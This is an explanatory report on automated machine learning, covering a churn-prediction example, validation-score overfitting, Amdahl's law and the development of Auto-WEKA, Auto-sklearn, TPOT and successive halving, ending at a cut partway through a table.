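# AutoML and the Automation of Machine-Learning Development

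## The steps of machine-learning development and the part AutoML automates

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that does part of a machine-learning developer's work. In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples, whereas conventional software follows a rule written by a programmer. Somebody still has to choose the examples, the learning algorithm that derives the rule from them, and the algorithm's many settings. AutoML software makes some of these choices by trying alternatives and comparing the results. *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zöller and Huber, 2019) traces the idea, which is older than the name, to commercial products of the 1990s that tuned a few algorithms automatically.

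AutoML software has two intended users, whom *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) calls the data scientist and the domain expert. The data scientist understands machine learning but knows little about the business or science at hand, while the domain expert knows the business or science but little about machine learning. AutoML should save the data scientist time and, more ambitiously, let the domain expert work without a data scientist.

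### One project from start to finish

Companies that sell subscriptions want to know which customers are about to cancel, or "churn". In 2018 KKBOX, a music-streaming service in Asia, supplied three years of customer records for a public competition to predict churn. *Predicting Customer Churn* (Gregory, 2018) describes the entry that came first out of 575.

Before a program can learn to predict whether a customer will cancel, someone has to decide what counts as cancelling, and by when. Under the competition's rule, subscribers had churned if they did not renew within 30 days of their subscription's expiry. Applying this rule to past subscribers gives each of them a label, yes or no, and the algorithm learns to predict these labels.

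A company that plans to send at-risk customers a gift or a discount could frame the problem differently, by predicting who would stay because of the offer instead of who is likely to leave. Eva Ascarza of Harvard Business School compared the two approaches in field studies at a membership organisation and a mobile operator. Aiming the offer at the customers most likely to respond, instead of those most likely to leave, lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. A better algorithm for predicting cancellations would not have exposed the problem with targeting the customers most likely to leave. The new framing also requires different data, since the company must first try the offer on a random sample of customers.

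With the question settled, Gregory cleaned the records by removing outliers, filling in missing values and converting dates into a usable format. Gregory also threw out the labels the organisers had provided for January and February 2017 and generated new ones with the organisers' script.

Gregory then built 208 features, the quantities that the algorithm receives about each customer. Gregory converted most dates into elapsed days, because the same date can be recent in the January data but old in the February data. For example, a customer who last logged in on 30 January has a value of 1 in the January data and, without another login, 29 in the February data. A script added the features one at a time, retrained the model and kept those that improved its predictions for February. Gregory also removed some near-duplicates by hand, which left 76 features.

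Gregory built the model with XGBoost, a software library that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Gregory tried three alternatives, tuned XGBoost's settings on the February data, and then blended its predictions with those of a similar library, LightGBM, in an 88 to 12 ratio.

The organisers scored entries by log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Gregory scored 0.0797, roughly what a forecaster would get by giving 92% to the correct outcome every time, and the runner-up scored 0.0893. Other teams had also used XGBoost, and Gregory credits the features for the difference.

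The competition ended there, but a company would now have to deploy the model, which means connecting it to live data and acting on its predictions. An accurate prediction does not guarantee a useful action. Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations*, report a large experiment in which a service recommended cheaper plans to some customers to keep them from leaving. Over the next three months, 10% of those customers left, compared with 6% of those who received no recommendation. The messages seem to have disrupted the inertia that would otherwise have kept some customers, and to have drawn their attention to their past usage.

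Someone must then decide what to try next. Gregory's list included more tuning, other ways of combining models and further features. A company with disappointing results might go all the way back and change the label. This repeated cycle is the development loop. A widely used description by Amershi and colleagues divides it into nine steps. *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations* (2024) lists them as requirements, data collection, cleaning, labelling, feature engineering, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring.

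### Pipelines, hyperparameters and the search space

A pipeline is the full chain of steps from raw data to prediction. Zöller and Huber define it by its structure (which steps, in which order), the algorithm chosen for each step, and the hyperparameters of those algorithms. A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer fixes before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. The tests at the tree's branches are not hyperparameters, because the algorithm learns them from the data.

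The search space is the set of candidates that a search method is allowed to try. It grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. Five hyperparameters with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, and at one minute per combination a single computer would need 69 days to train them all. Some hyperparameters also matter only for some candidates. Tree depth, for example, matters only if the pipeline contains trees. Systems that choose the algorithm and its settings together, an approach known as CASH, treat the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter.

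There is no known formula for how the error depends on these choices, so the usual mathematical shortcuts for finding a minimum do not apply. Finding out how good a pipeline is for a given dataset requires training it and measuring its error. Zöller and Huber describe human experts doing much the same, starting with a simple pipeline and default settings, changing a part, looking at the result, and stopping when it is good enough.

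AutoML automates this trial and error. In 2020 Karmaker and colleagues observed that people still had to define the prediction task and compile the training and test data before using existing systems, then interpret the results and make recommendations afterwards. Researchers had also automated parts of data cleaning and feature processing, but framing the task was still entirely manual. In the KKBOX project, AutoML software could have compared the libraries, tuned them and set the weights of the blend, but it would have applied the 30-day rule without checking it.

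### Why the best validation score is too good

Any such search needs a way to compare candidates. A model's performance on the examples it learned from is a poor measure, because the model can memorise them. Developers therefore divide their data into three parts. The algorithm learns from the training data, the developer or the AutoML system uses the validation data to choose between candidates, and the test data serve only to judge the final choice. Gregory used January for training, February for validation and March for testing.

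The test data are necessary because the best candidate's validation score tends to overstate its true performance. Each validation score reflects the candidate's true performance plus some luck in which customers are in the validation data. The candidate with the highest score tends to be both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to new customers.

Suppose 100 models are all 80% accurate, and a developer checks each on 1,000 customers. The scores will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 will on average score a little over 83%, although it is no better than the rest. In practice, candidates are checked on the same validation customers and make many of the same mistakes, so the best score usually overstates accuracy by less than this. But the overstatement grows with the number of candidates,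 and AutoML is designed to try many.

An inflated score does harm only when luck leads the search to choose a worse candidate. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens by re-examining search records from seven earlier studies. They compared the final winner's test error with that of every earlier leader in the same search. They excluded the roughly 38.5% of runs in which no leader beat the starting configuration by more than 0.001 on test data. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the search lost no test performance by continuing. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first configuration tried. The rate varied widely, from almost no losses in one collection of runs to severe losses in more than 15% of runs in two others. The danger is greatest with small datasets.

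Decisions about cleaning and features can cause the same problem as hyperparameters in the narrow sense. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) points out that these decisions are settings too, and that a developer who makes them by looking at validation scores is also searching. Gregory consulted the February data for each of 208 features before tuning anything, and used the competition's leaderboard to set the weights of the final blend, which made the leaderboard a second validation set. Researchers have proposed remedies, such as splitting the data again for each candidate, but have not agreed on one.

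### Three meanings of "automation"

In this field, "automation" can mean three different things. Software may apply known methods to new data, as when it tunes XGBoost on KKBOX's customer data. It may invent better methods, such as a learning algorithm that improves on XGBoost and that other people can use on other problems. Or it may run the whole development process without people, including choosing the problem and judging whether the answer is good.

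Success in applying known methods is weak evidence that a system can invent new ones or run the development loop. A search can return only what its search space contains, and in a conventional AutoML system people wrote every algorithm in that space. People also supplied the labels and the measure of success. Inventing methods is also not the same as running the loop. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, describes agents (language models that write and run code in steps) that designed every experiment in a project on how weak AI models can supervise stronger ones, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

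The loop in AI research differs somewhat from that of a churn project. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide it into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They treat automation as a matter of degree, ranging from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. The far end is what Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. The company wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

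### Amdahl's law

Automating one step of the loop completely may still save little time overall. Suppose that a project takes time T, and that a share p of this time goes to a step that software makes s times as fast. The other steps still take (1 − p)T, and the accelerated step now takes pT/s. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If tuning takes 20% of a project and software makes it 20 times as fast, the project runs 1.235 times as fast, as *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) calculates for a comparable case in chip design. If tuning becomes instantaneous, the figure rises only to 1.25: a project of 100 days now takes 80. Doubling the speed of a project requires automating steps that fill at least half its time, and a tenfold gain requires at least 90%. (The 20% is an illustration; surveys of how practitioners spend their time come later.)

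The formula is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) argued for fast single processors over machines that split their work among many processors, because part of a program's work cannot be split. The same reasoning applies to organisations. Anthropic reports that once its AI models were writing much more of its code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

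Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work done in sequence. Development projects fit that description only loosely, because their steps overlap and the amount of work can change. A team that can tune a model in minutes may test ten ways of framing the question instead of one, and end up with a better model in the same number of days. The share p can also change, because a tool that writes code may speed up cleaning, debugging and deployment at once. The formula is still useful for avoiding the mistake of treating the speed-up of one step as the speed-up of the whole project.

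In AI research, unlike churn prediction, a better model may well help to build the next one, so gains could accumulate from one round to the next. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that by January 2026 AI systems were an increasingly integral part of research at leading AI companies, and that some observers took this as a sign that full automation was coming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, called it unclear how much such automation would accelerate AI development. By September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) judged that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level at which progress would feed on itself, but that newer systems were probably getting close. The questions are therefore how much of the development loop software has taken over and how that affects the pace of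 AI progress.

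## Auto-WEKA: choosing an algorithm and its settings together, 2009 to 2013

Around 2010, developers who didn't accept the default settings mostly tuned them by hand, by grid search, or both. In a grid search, the developer lists a few values for each hyperparameter, and the computer trains a model with every combination. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) give some reasons why these methods had survived decades of research into better ones. Hand tuning needs no extra software and gives researchers a feel for the problem, although other people struggle to reproduce the results. Grid search is easy to program and to spread over many computers, and it is reliable with one or two hyperparameters, but the number of combinations multiplies with each one added. Bergstra and Bengio showed that trying combinations at random usually works better than grid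 search.

### Why random search beats a grid

Suppose a developer can do only nine training runs and wants to tune a neural network's learning rate, which is the size of each correction during training, and its penalty on large weights. A three-by-three grid tries three learning rates, each with three penalties. If the penalty hardly matters on this dataset, the grid effectively tests only three candidates, while nine random combinations would test nine different learning rates.

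If the good learning rates fill an unknown tenth of the range, three evenly spaced values will hit that tenth about one time in three. Nine random values will hit it with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. The developer does not need to know in advance which of the two settings matters.

Bergstra and Bengio tested this on eight image datasets from an earlier study, in which researchers had tuned neural networks with grids of about 100 trials on average. With seven hyperparameters to set, eight random trials did as well as the grids or better. A statistical analysis of the trials suggested that this was because only one to four of the seven hyperparameters had much effect on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but which others mattered varied by dataset, so no single grid would have been efficient for all of them. Even a grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters requires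 256 trials.

Random search did less well on a harder problem, setting the 32 hyperparameters of deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network. Compared with experts who combined hand tuning with grid search, it did equally well on four of seven datasets, better on one and worse on two.

### Bayesian optimization

Random search makes no use of its own results, so the hundredth trial is as blind as the first. A person tuning by hand at least looks at what has worked so far. Bayesian optimization automates this with a second, much cheaper model, the surrogate, which predicts how well untried settings will do. The search repeats three steps until its time runs out:

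1. Fit the surrogate to the results so far. For any candidate, it then gives a predicted error and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.
2. Use these predictions to score many untried candidates, and pick the one with the highest score.
3. Train the real model with those settings, measure its validation error and add the result to the record.

The usual score is the expected improvement. If the lowest error so far is c_min and a new candidate turns out to have error c, the improvement is c_min − c, or zero if the candidate is worse, because the search can keep its old best. Before the trial, c is unknown. If the surrogate describes it by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average improvement is

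EI = σ · [u · Φ(u) + φ(u)], where u = (c_min − μ) / σ

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u, and Φ(u) is the area under the curve to the left of u.

Suppose the best error so far is 20%. Candidate A resembles earlier successes, and the surrogate predicts an error of 19% with a standard deviation of 1 point, so u = 1 and the expected improvement is 1.08 points. Candidate B comes from a part of the search space with few trials, and the surrogate predicts an error of 22% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so u = −0.4 and the expected improvement is 1.15 points. The optimizer therefore tries B next, even though its predicted error is worse than the current best, because B has a fair chance of being much better.

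If B's error is 18%, c_min becomes 18%. Unless the prediction for A changes, A's expected improvement drops to 0.08 points, and the search will probably continue near B. If B's error is 26%, the predicted errors for similar candidates rise, and the search will probably try A next.

### The choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter

In the methods described so far, the developer has already chosen the learning algorithm. But an algorithm that does badly with its default settings may do best once tuned, so a developer who chooses before tuning can reject the best algorithm. Tuning every algorithm thoroughly before choosing avoids this but wastes most of the computing time on algorithms that won't be used.

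In *Particle Swarm Model Selection*, Escalante, Montes and Sucar (2009) made an early attempt to search for an algorithm and its settings together. They included data preparation in the task, which they called full model selection. Their software could combine three preprocessing methods, 12 ways of selecting features and 10 classifiers (algorithms that sort examples into categories). It described each candidate by 16 numbers representing the chosen methods and their settings. A swarm of candidates moved through this 16-dimensional space, each pulled towards the best point it had visited and the best point any of them had visited. In a model-selection competition, their best entry ranked eighth overall and fifth among entries that used no knowledge of the subject matter.

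In *Auto-WEKA* (2013), Thornton, Hutter and colleagues named the problem combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization, or CASH, and the name is still used. They wrote that they had found no evidence of earlier work on it, but they had overlooked the earlier particle swarm system, which Hutter (2023), in *A Decade of AutoML*, lists among the related systems of the time. Auto-WEKA added a formal statement of the problem, a much larger search space and Bayesian optimization to search it.

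The formal statement relies on k-fold cross-validation, which makes fuller use of the data than a single split into training and validation sets. The developer divides the available data into k equal parts, or folds, and trains the model k times, each time holding back a different part, Vᵢ, for validation and training on the rest, Tᵢ. The average of the k validation errors is the candidate's score. Suppose there are m algorithms, A₁ to Aₘ, and Λⱼ is the set of possible settings for algorithm Aⱼ. The CASH problem is to find the algorithm Aⱼ and the settings λ in Λⱼ that minimise

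(1/k) · [L(Aⱼ, λ, T₁, V₁) + … + L(Aⱼ, λ, Tₖ, Vₖ)]

where L(Aⱼ, λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ) is the loss on Vᵢ after training Aⱼ with settings λ on Tᵢ. In Auto-WEKA the loss is the share of wrong predictions.

Thornton and colleagues combined the choice of algorithm and the choice of its settings into a single search by adding a hyperparameter, λᵣ, whose value is the name of the algorithm. The combined search space contains λᵣ and the hyperparameters of all m algorithms, most of which are inactive for any given candidate. Hutter illustrates this with two classifiers. If λᵣ is "random forest", a method that averages many decision trees, the search must also set the number of trees and their maximum depth. If λᵣ is "support vector machine", a method that looks for a boundary between the classes, the search must instead set the shape of the boundary and the penalty for errors.

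The approach came from the team's earlier work on algorithm configuration, the search for the best settings of any program. In UBC Computer Science's *A KDD Test of Time award highlights the evolution of machine learning* (2023), Kevin Leyton-Brown, one of the four authors, describes treating alternative algorithms as parameters of one "super-algorithm", which users can then adjust to their own problem.

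### How SMAC and TPE handle inactive settings

Inactive settings complicate Bayesian optimization. The surrogate in many earlier systems was a Gaussian process, which predicts a candidate's error from the errors of similar candidates. But similarity is hard to define between a forest with 100 trees and a support vector machine, which has no trees. Auto-WEKA came in two versions, each built on one of the two available methods that could handle inactive settings.

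SMAC, which Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown published in 2011, uses a random forest as its surrogate. This forest predicts the candidates' errors and is separate from any random forests among the candidates. SMAC fills in default values for inactive settings so that every candidate has a complete list. A tree in the surrogate can then branch on whether a setting is active and use its value only if it is. SMAC uses the average of the trees' predictions as μ and computes σ from their spread.

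SMAC also saves time by evaluating candidates fold by fold. It compares a new candidate with the current best on one fold, then on two, and so on, and drops the candidate the first time it fails to beat the current best. With ten folds, SMAC may reject a poor candidate in a tenth of the time a full evaluation takes. Because the surrogate may be misleading, SMAC picks every second candidate at random.

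TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, estimates which settings are typical of good trials, rather than predicting the error from the settings. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) defined "good" as the best 15% of trials so far. TPE estimates one density, ℓ(λ), from the settings of these trials and another, g(λ), from the settings of the rest. The paper showed that expected improvement rises with the ratio ℓ(λ)/g(λ), so TPE draws many candidates at random and tries the one with the highest ratio. A learning rate that is three times as common among good trials as among the others has a ratio of 3.

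TPE handles inactive settings by keeping a separate density for each hyperparameter and updating it only with trials in which that hyperparameter was active. The score of a support vector machine therefore depends on how often support vector machines have done well and with which settings, and is unaffected by settings that belong only to other algorithms, such as the number of trees. However, TPE treats settings on separate branches of the search space as independent, even where they interact.

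Bergstra and colleagues tried TPE on the two datasets that had given random search the most trouble with deep belief networks. After up to 200 trials, TPE reached test errors of 14.1% and 44.6%, compared with 19.0% and 50.5% for random search and 18.6% and 47.4% for the experts' earlier manual search. But the experts had needed only 82 and 27 trials, and the automatic methods took around 80 trials to match them on the second dataset. Bergstra and colleagues also warned that a poor surrogate can make such a search arbitrarily bad.

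### What Auto-WEKA searched

WEKA is a free machine-learning package with a graphical interface, popular with beginners. It offered them 39 classification algorithms and left them to choose. Thornton and colleagues put all 39 into Auto-WEKA's search space:

- 27 base classifiers, such as decision trees, support vector machines and simple neural networks
- 10 meta-methods, which take one base classifier and try to improve it, for example by training many copies on different samples of the data
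- 2 ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of up to five base classifiers

Auto-WEKA could also discard some features before training a classifier, using one of three search methods and one of eight ways of evaluating features. In total, it had 786 hyperparameters to set.

With at most ten values for each numerical setting, the base classifiers allow roughly 10⁸ candidates. Ensembles of five allow about (10⁸)⁵, or 10⁴⁰. Feature selection multiplies this by about 10⁶, and the settings of the meta-methods and ensembles multiply it by another ten, for a total of about 10⁴⁷. No search could try more than a tiny fraction of these candidates, so the result depends almost entirely on which ones it tries.

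### Results on 21 datasets

The team tested Auto-WEKA on 21 well-known classification datasets, each with between 420 and 50,000 training examples. Each run lasted 30 hours. To imitate a typical workstation with four processors, the team grouped runs in fours and kept the run with the best cross-validation score from each group, using 120 processor-hours per dataset.

They compared Auto-WEKA with two simpler methods. One trained all 39 algorithms with default settings and kept the one that did best in cross-validation. The other searched randomly over grids of settings for the 27 base classifiers, also included the 39 defaults, and used an average of 400 processor-hours per dataset.

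The tests confirmed that the choice of algorithm matters. With default settings, the best algorithm on a dataset named Dorothea got 4.9% of test cases wrong, and the worst got 99.2% wrong. Every algorithm had an error at least 22% higher than the best algorithm's on at least one dataset.

In cross-validation, Auto-WEKA beat random search on 20 of the 21 datasets, using less than a third of the computing time on average. SMAC found better candidates than TPE on 19. On test data, Thornton and colleagues report that Auto-WEKA beat both simpler methods on 15 datasets, tied on three and lost on three. But they counted whichever of Auto-WEKA's two versions did better on each test set, and a user could not have known which to pick. By the error rates in the paper, the SMAC version, which the team recommended, beat both methods on 12 datasets, including the eight largest, tied on three and lost on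 six. The TPE version did far worse than random search on one set of handwritten digits, with a test error of 18.0% compared with 3.8%.

These results could be due to Auto-WEKA's cleverer search, to its meta-methods and ensembles, which the random search could use only with default settings, if at all, or to both. Kotthoff, Thornton and colleagues (2019) made a cleaner comparison in *Auto-WEKA*, a book chapter that revisits the experiment. They gave random search the same 120 processor-hours as the SMAC version of Auto-WEKA and let it sample algorithms and settings freely. Auto-WEKA had the lower average test error on 18 of the 21 datasets. On Convex, it reached 23.2%, against 31.2% for random search. This is good evidence that learning from earlier trials helps.

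An exhaustive grid search over the base classifiers took more than 10,000 processor-hours on each of six datasets. On one of these, the handwritten digits, it beat Auto-WEKA by 2.6% to 3.6%. Compared with this grid search, random search and the default settings, Auto-WEKA had the lowest average test error on 11 of the 21 datasets, although the chapter's text gives the number as 15.

### Where the validation score misled the search

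Auto-WEKA's gains shrank on new data. In the 2013 experiment, its cross-validation error was more than 15% lower than the simpler methods' on 12 datasets, but its test error was that much lower on only five. The table compares the SMAC version with random search on two of the smallest datasets and two larger ones.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random search, validation error | Random search, test error | Auto-WEKA, validation error | Auto-WEKA, test error |
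|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexter | 420 | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GermanCredit | 700 | 22.5% | 27.3% | 19.6% | 28.3% |
| Convex | 8,000 | 28.5% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10-Small | 10,000 | 65.1% | 64.5% | 57.8% | 55.9% |

On GermanCredit, a dataset of loan applicants, Auto-WEKA's validation error was almost three points lower than random search's, but its test error was one point higher. The validation gain did not carry over to the test set, though one point is only three of the 300 test applicants, too few to show that Auto-WEKA chose a worse model. On Convex and CIFAR-10-Small, the gains carried over in full. Thornton and colleagues attribute the difference to dataset size.

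Auto-WEKA lost on Amazon, a dataset with 49 classes and only 1,050 training examples, because of its search rather than overfitting. It was already behind in cross-validation. A support vector machine with default settings did very well, and most Auto-WEKA runs failed to find anything as good in 30 hours.

The team had noticed overfitting in early trials, so they added a check for it. Auto-WEKA set aside 30% of its training data from the search, then tested whether each new best candidate had also improved on these reserved examples. For the SMAC version, the rank correlation between search scores and reserved-data scores was 0.87 on the handwritten digits but only 0.20 on GermanCredit. On Secom, another small dataset, it was −0.56, so candidates that scored better in the search tended to do worse on the reserved data. The team called the correlation a weak signal and advised caution, because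 a high correlation does not guarantee a small gap between the scores. The check also left less data for the search, which is a particular problem for small datasets.

### What people still fixed in advance

People had made many choices before a user of Auto-WEKA could supply a dataset, press a button and wait. The developers of WEKA had written all 39 algorithms. Thornton and colleagues had set the range of every hyperparameter and decided how to sample it. They gave every value of a tree's maximum depth the same chance, but spread the trials for some penalties evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the search would be about as likely to try 0.001 as 0.1. They also fixed the order of the steps, with feature selection always before training, and set the limits on time and memory. They left the settings of SMAC and TPE at their defaults.

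The measure of success was also fixed. Auto-WEKA minimised the share of wrong predictions, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. If 2% of a company's customers cancel, a model that predicts nobody will is 98% accurate but useless for deciding whom to contact. Choosing a better measure requires knowing what the predictions are for, and the data Auto-WEKA received did not include that information.

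Auto-WEKA also started each 30-hour search without using results from earlier datasets, whereas an experienced data scientist has some idea of what to try first. Auto-WEKA's successor, Auto-sklearn, later used such results to choose its first trials.

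## Auto-sklearn and the search over whole pipelines, 2015 to 2020

Auto-WEKA started every search from scratch and kept only one of the many candidates it had trained. Auto-sklearn, which a group at the University of Freiburg released in 2015, changed both. It is built on scikit-learn, a widely used free machine-learning library for Python. *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning*, by Feurer, Klein and colleagues, describes the system's three parts: a space of pipelines to search, a record of what worked on earlier datasets, and a method for combining the models that the search has trained.

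### The pipeline space

Auto-sklearn's search space contains 15 classification algorithms, 14 feature preprocessing methods and 4 data preprocessing methods. The data preprocessors run first, filling in missing values, turning categories into yes-or-no columns, rescaling numbers and giving rare classes more weight. At most one feature preprocessor follows, which might discard uninformative features or compress many correlated features into a few. The classifier comes last.

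Together these components have 110 hyperparameters, compared with 786 in Auto-WEKA, and most of them are active only if the search has picked their component. The space is smaller mainly because Feurer and colleagues left out classifiers built from other classifiers. Auto-WEKA had to train five models to evaluate one ensemble of five. Auto-sklearn builds its ensembles afterwards from models it has already trained, which takes almost no extra computation. It searches with SMAC, the Bayesian optimization method that had done best in Auto-WEKA.

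### Meta-learning: starting from similar datasets

Bayesian optimization starts slowly in a large search space because its surrogate model has no results to learn from at first. Meta-learning lets the search start with results from earlier datasets.

Feurer and colleagues prepared this memory in advance. They ran SMAC for 24 hours on two thirds of the data in each of 140 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, and stored the pipeline that did best on the remaining third. Users of Auto-sklearn do not have to repeat these searches, which took 3,360 hours in total.

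They also described each dataset by 38 numbers, called meta-features. Some are counts of examples, features and classes. Others are statistics, such as how skewed the features are or how evenly the examples are spread over the classes. For a new dataset, Auto-sklearn computes the same 38 numbers and measures the distance to each stored dataset by adding up the absolute differences.

Suppose there were only three meta-features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and a new dataset had the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. A stored dataset with values 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 would be at a distance of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. Another with values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 would be at a distance of 0.7 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.9. Auto-sklearn would give priority to the pipeline that had worked on the closer stored dataset.

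Auto-sklearn uses meta-learning to find decent pipelines quickly. It tries all the stored pipelines from the 25 datasets nearest to the new one, then passes the results to SMAC, which fine-tunes from there.

The meta-features don't describe what the data mean, so the search on a churn dataset could start from a pipeline that had worked on particle physics data of similar size and shape. The team also left out the scores of a few simple models on the new dataset, a kind of meta-feature known to be effective, because they would have taken too long to compute.

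### Building an ensemble from the search's leftovers

A search trains many models that are nearly as good as the best one. Averaging the predictions of several models often works better than using the best one alone, if each is good and they make different mistakes. Feurer and colleagues found that giving equal weight to every model from the search did not work well, and that two more elaborate ways of setting the weights overfitted the validation data. They settled on ensemble selection, a greedy method that Caruana and colleagues had published in 2004. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the ensemble's validation score. It can add the same model more than once, which increases that model's weight.

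Suppose a search has trained three models to predict churn, and the validation data consist of two customers who both cancelled. The ideal prediction for each is 1.

| Model | Prediction for customer 1 | Prediction for customer 2 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The first round picks A, the best single model. In the second round, adding B would give average predictions of 0.85 and 0.4 and an error of 0.38, slightly worse than A alone. Adding C gives 0.6 and 0.65 and an error of 0.28, so the method adds C. C is the worst model on its own, but it is right about the customer that A gets wrong. The third round picks A again, which gives A a weight of two thirds.

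Auto-sklearn runs 50 such rounds. In this example, the final weights would be about 0.6 for A and 0.4 for C. The procedure would never add B, because B makes the same mistake as A and is no better elsewhere. It automates the blending that the winner of the KKBOX churn competition did by hand.

### How much each part added

Feurer and colleagues first tested a plain version of Auto-sklearn, without meta-learning or ensembles, on the 21 datasets from the Auto-WEKA experiment. It did significantly better than Auto-WEKA on six, tied on 12 and lost on three. On the Amazon dataset, where Auto-WEKA's search had done poorly, Auto-sklearn's test error was 16.0% and Auto-WEKA's was 30.0%. On the three datasets where Auto-WEKA won, more than half of its runs had chosen a type of decision tree that scikit-learn did not offer, so Auto-sklearn could not have found it even with a better search.

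The third system in the comparison was hyperopt-sklearn, an earlier project that also searched over scikit-learn's components. It crashed on five of the 21 datasets, tied with the best system on nine, and lost on seven.

To measure the effect of the two additions, the team ran four versions of Auto-sklearn on the 140 OpenML datasets: the plain version, one with meta-learning, one with ensembles and one with both. Each run had one hour of processor time and at most six minutes for any single model. When tested on one dataset, the system could use only what it had stored about the other 139.

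They scored the runs by balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in each class. A churn model that predicts nobody will cancel has a balanced error rate of 50%, because its error rate is 0% for customers who stay and 100% for those who leave.

Meta-learning made the largest difference, starting with the first pipeline tried. Its advantage shrank over the hour as the plain version found good pipelines and caught up on some datasets. Ensembles helped with or without meta-learning, but sooner with it, probably because good models were available earlier. These comparisons use average ranks, which do not measure how much a user would gain. A version that beats the others by a hundredth of a percentage point on every dataset gets the same rank as one that halves their errors.

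A further experiment gives better evidence of the value of searching over many algorithms. The team grouped the 140 datasets into 13 clusters, took one dataset from each, and compared Auto-sklearn with searches restricted to a single classifier. Auto-sklearn had 48 hours per run and the restricted searches had 24. No classifier was best on every dataset, and some that did very well on one failed on another. Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, had the lowest balanced error on one dataset, 1.8%, but 24.5% on another where a random forest had 2.6%. Auto-sklearn mostly offered protection against a bad choice of algorithm, with errors of 2.2% and 2.9% on the same two datasets. It was seldom the outright winner, and on one dataset it had 10.2% where a support vector machine had 6.8%.

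### The ChaLearn challenges

The AutoML challenges run by ChaLearn, an organisation that holds machine-learning competitions, were a stricter test than developers' own evaluations, in which the developers choose the datasets and the competing systems. In the automatic track, the software had to make predictions for new datasets within a fixed computing budget and without human help. Auto-sklearn won this track in the first phase of the first challenge. In the doctoral thesis *Robust and Efficient Automated Machine Learning*, Feurer (2022) reports that the team won both the first and second challenges with successive versions of the system.

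The first challenge also had a human track, in which people could work on the datasets themselves. An expert working with Auto-sklearn, which had weeks of processor time, came third. The result shows that Auto-sklearn was useful to a skilled data scientist, but it gives little evidence about whether a domain expert could have done as well without a data scientist.

Auto-sklearn's reliance on scikit-learn also limited it to small and medium-sized datasets, and Feurer and colleagues named deep learning as the obvious next step. In the 2016 challenge, Mendoza and colleagues won on three datasets with software that chose the structure and settings of neural networks.

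### TPOT: evolving the shape of the pipeline

Every Auto-sklearn pipeline has the same kinds of step in the same order. TPOT, the Tree-based Pipeline Optimization Tool, searches over the pipeline's structure as well. Randal Olson, Jason Moore and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania developed it from 2015 onwards, and it also takes its components from scikit-learn.

TPOT represents a pipeline as a tree whose leaves are copies of the dataset. In one pipeline, one step might compress the features of the first copy, while another keeps only the ten most informative features of the second. A third step then joins the two results and passes them to a random forest. Another pipeline might consist of a single classifier.

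The search uses genetic programming, which imitates natural selection:

1. Generate 100 random pipelines and measure their accuracy by cross-validation.
2. Select the best, counting both accuracy and brevity. A longer pipeline has to earn its extra steps by being more accurate.
3. Copy the selected pipelines and change the copies at random, by inserting a step, removing one, replacing one or altering a setting. Occasionally, swap parts between two pipelines.
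4. Evaluate the new pipelines and return to step 2, typically for 100 generations.

In 2016 Olson and Moore compared TPOT's evolved pipelines with a random forest of 500 trees on 150 classification datasets. TPOT was significantly more accurate on 21, slightly less accurate on four, and not clearly different on the rest. The comparison doesn't show how much of TPOT's benefit came from flexible pipeline shapes and how much from trying many algorithms and settings, which Auto-sklearn also does.

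The flexibility takes a lot of computation. Evaluating 100 generations of 100 pipelines, or 10,000 in total, would take a single processor almost seven days at one minute per pipeline.

### Successive halving: dropping weak candidates early

Most of that time goes to poor candidates, many of which look poor long before their training is complete. Successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar applied to hyperparameters in 2015, therefore gives every candidate a little training, drops the worst, gives the survivors more, and repeats until one is left. The original version dropped half in each round. Later versions usually keep only the best third and triple their training.

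The rounds below are for 81 candidates, each trained for at most 81 units. A unit could be one pass through the training data.

| Round | Candidates | Units per candidate | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
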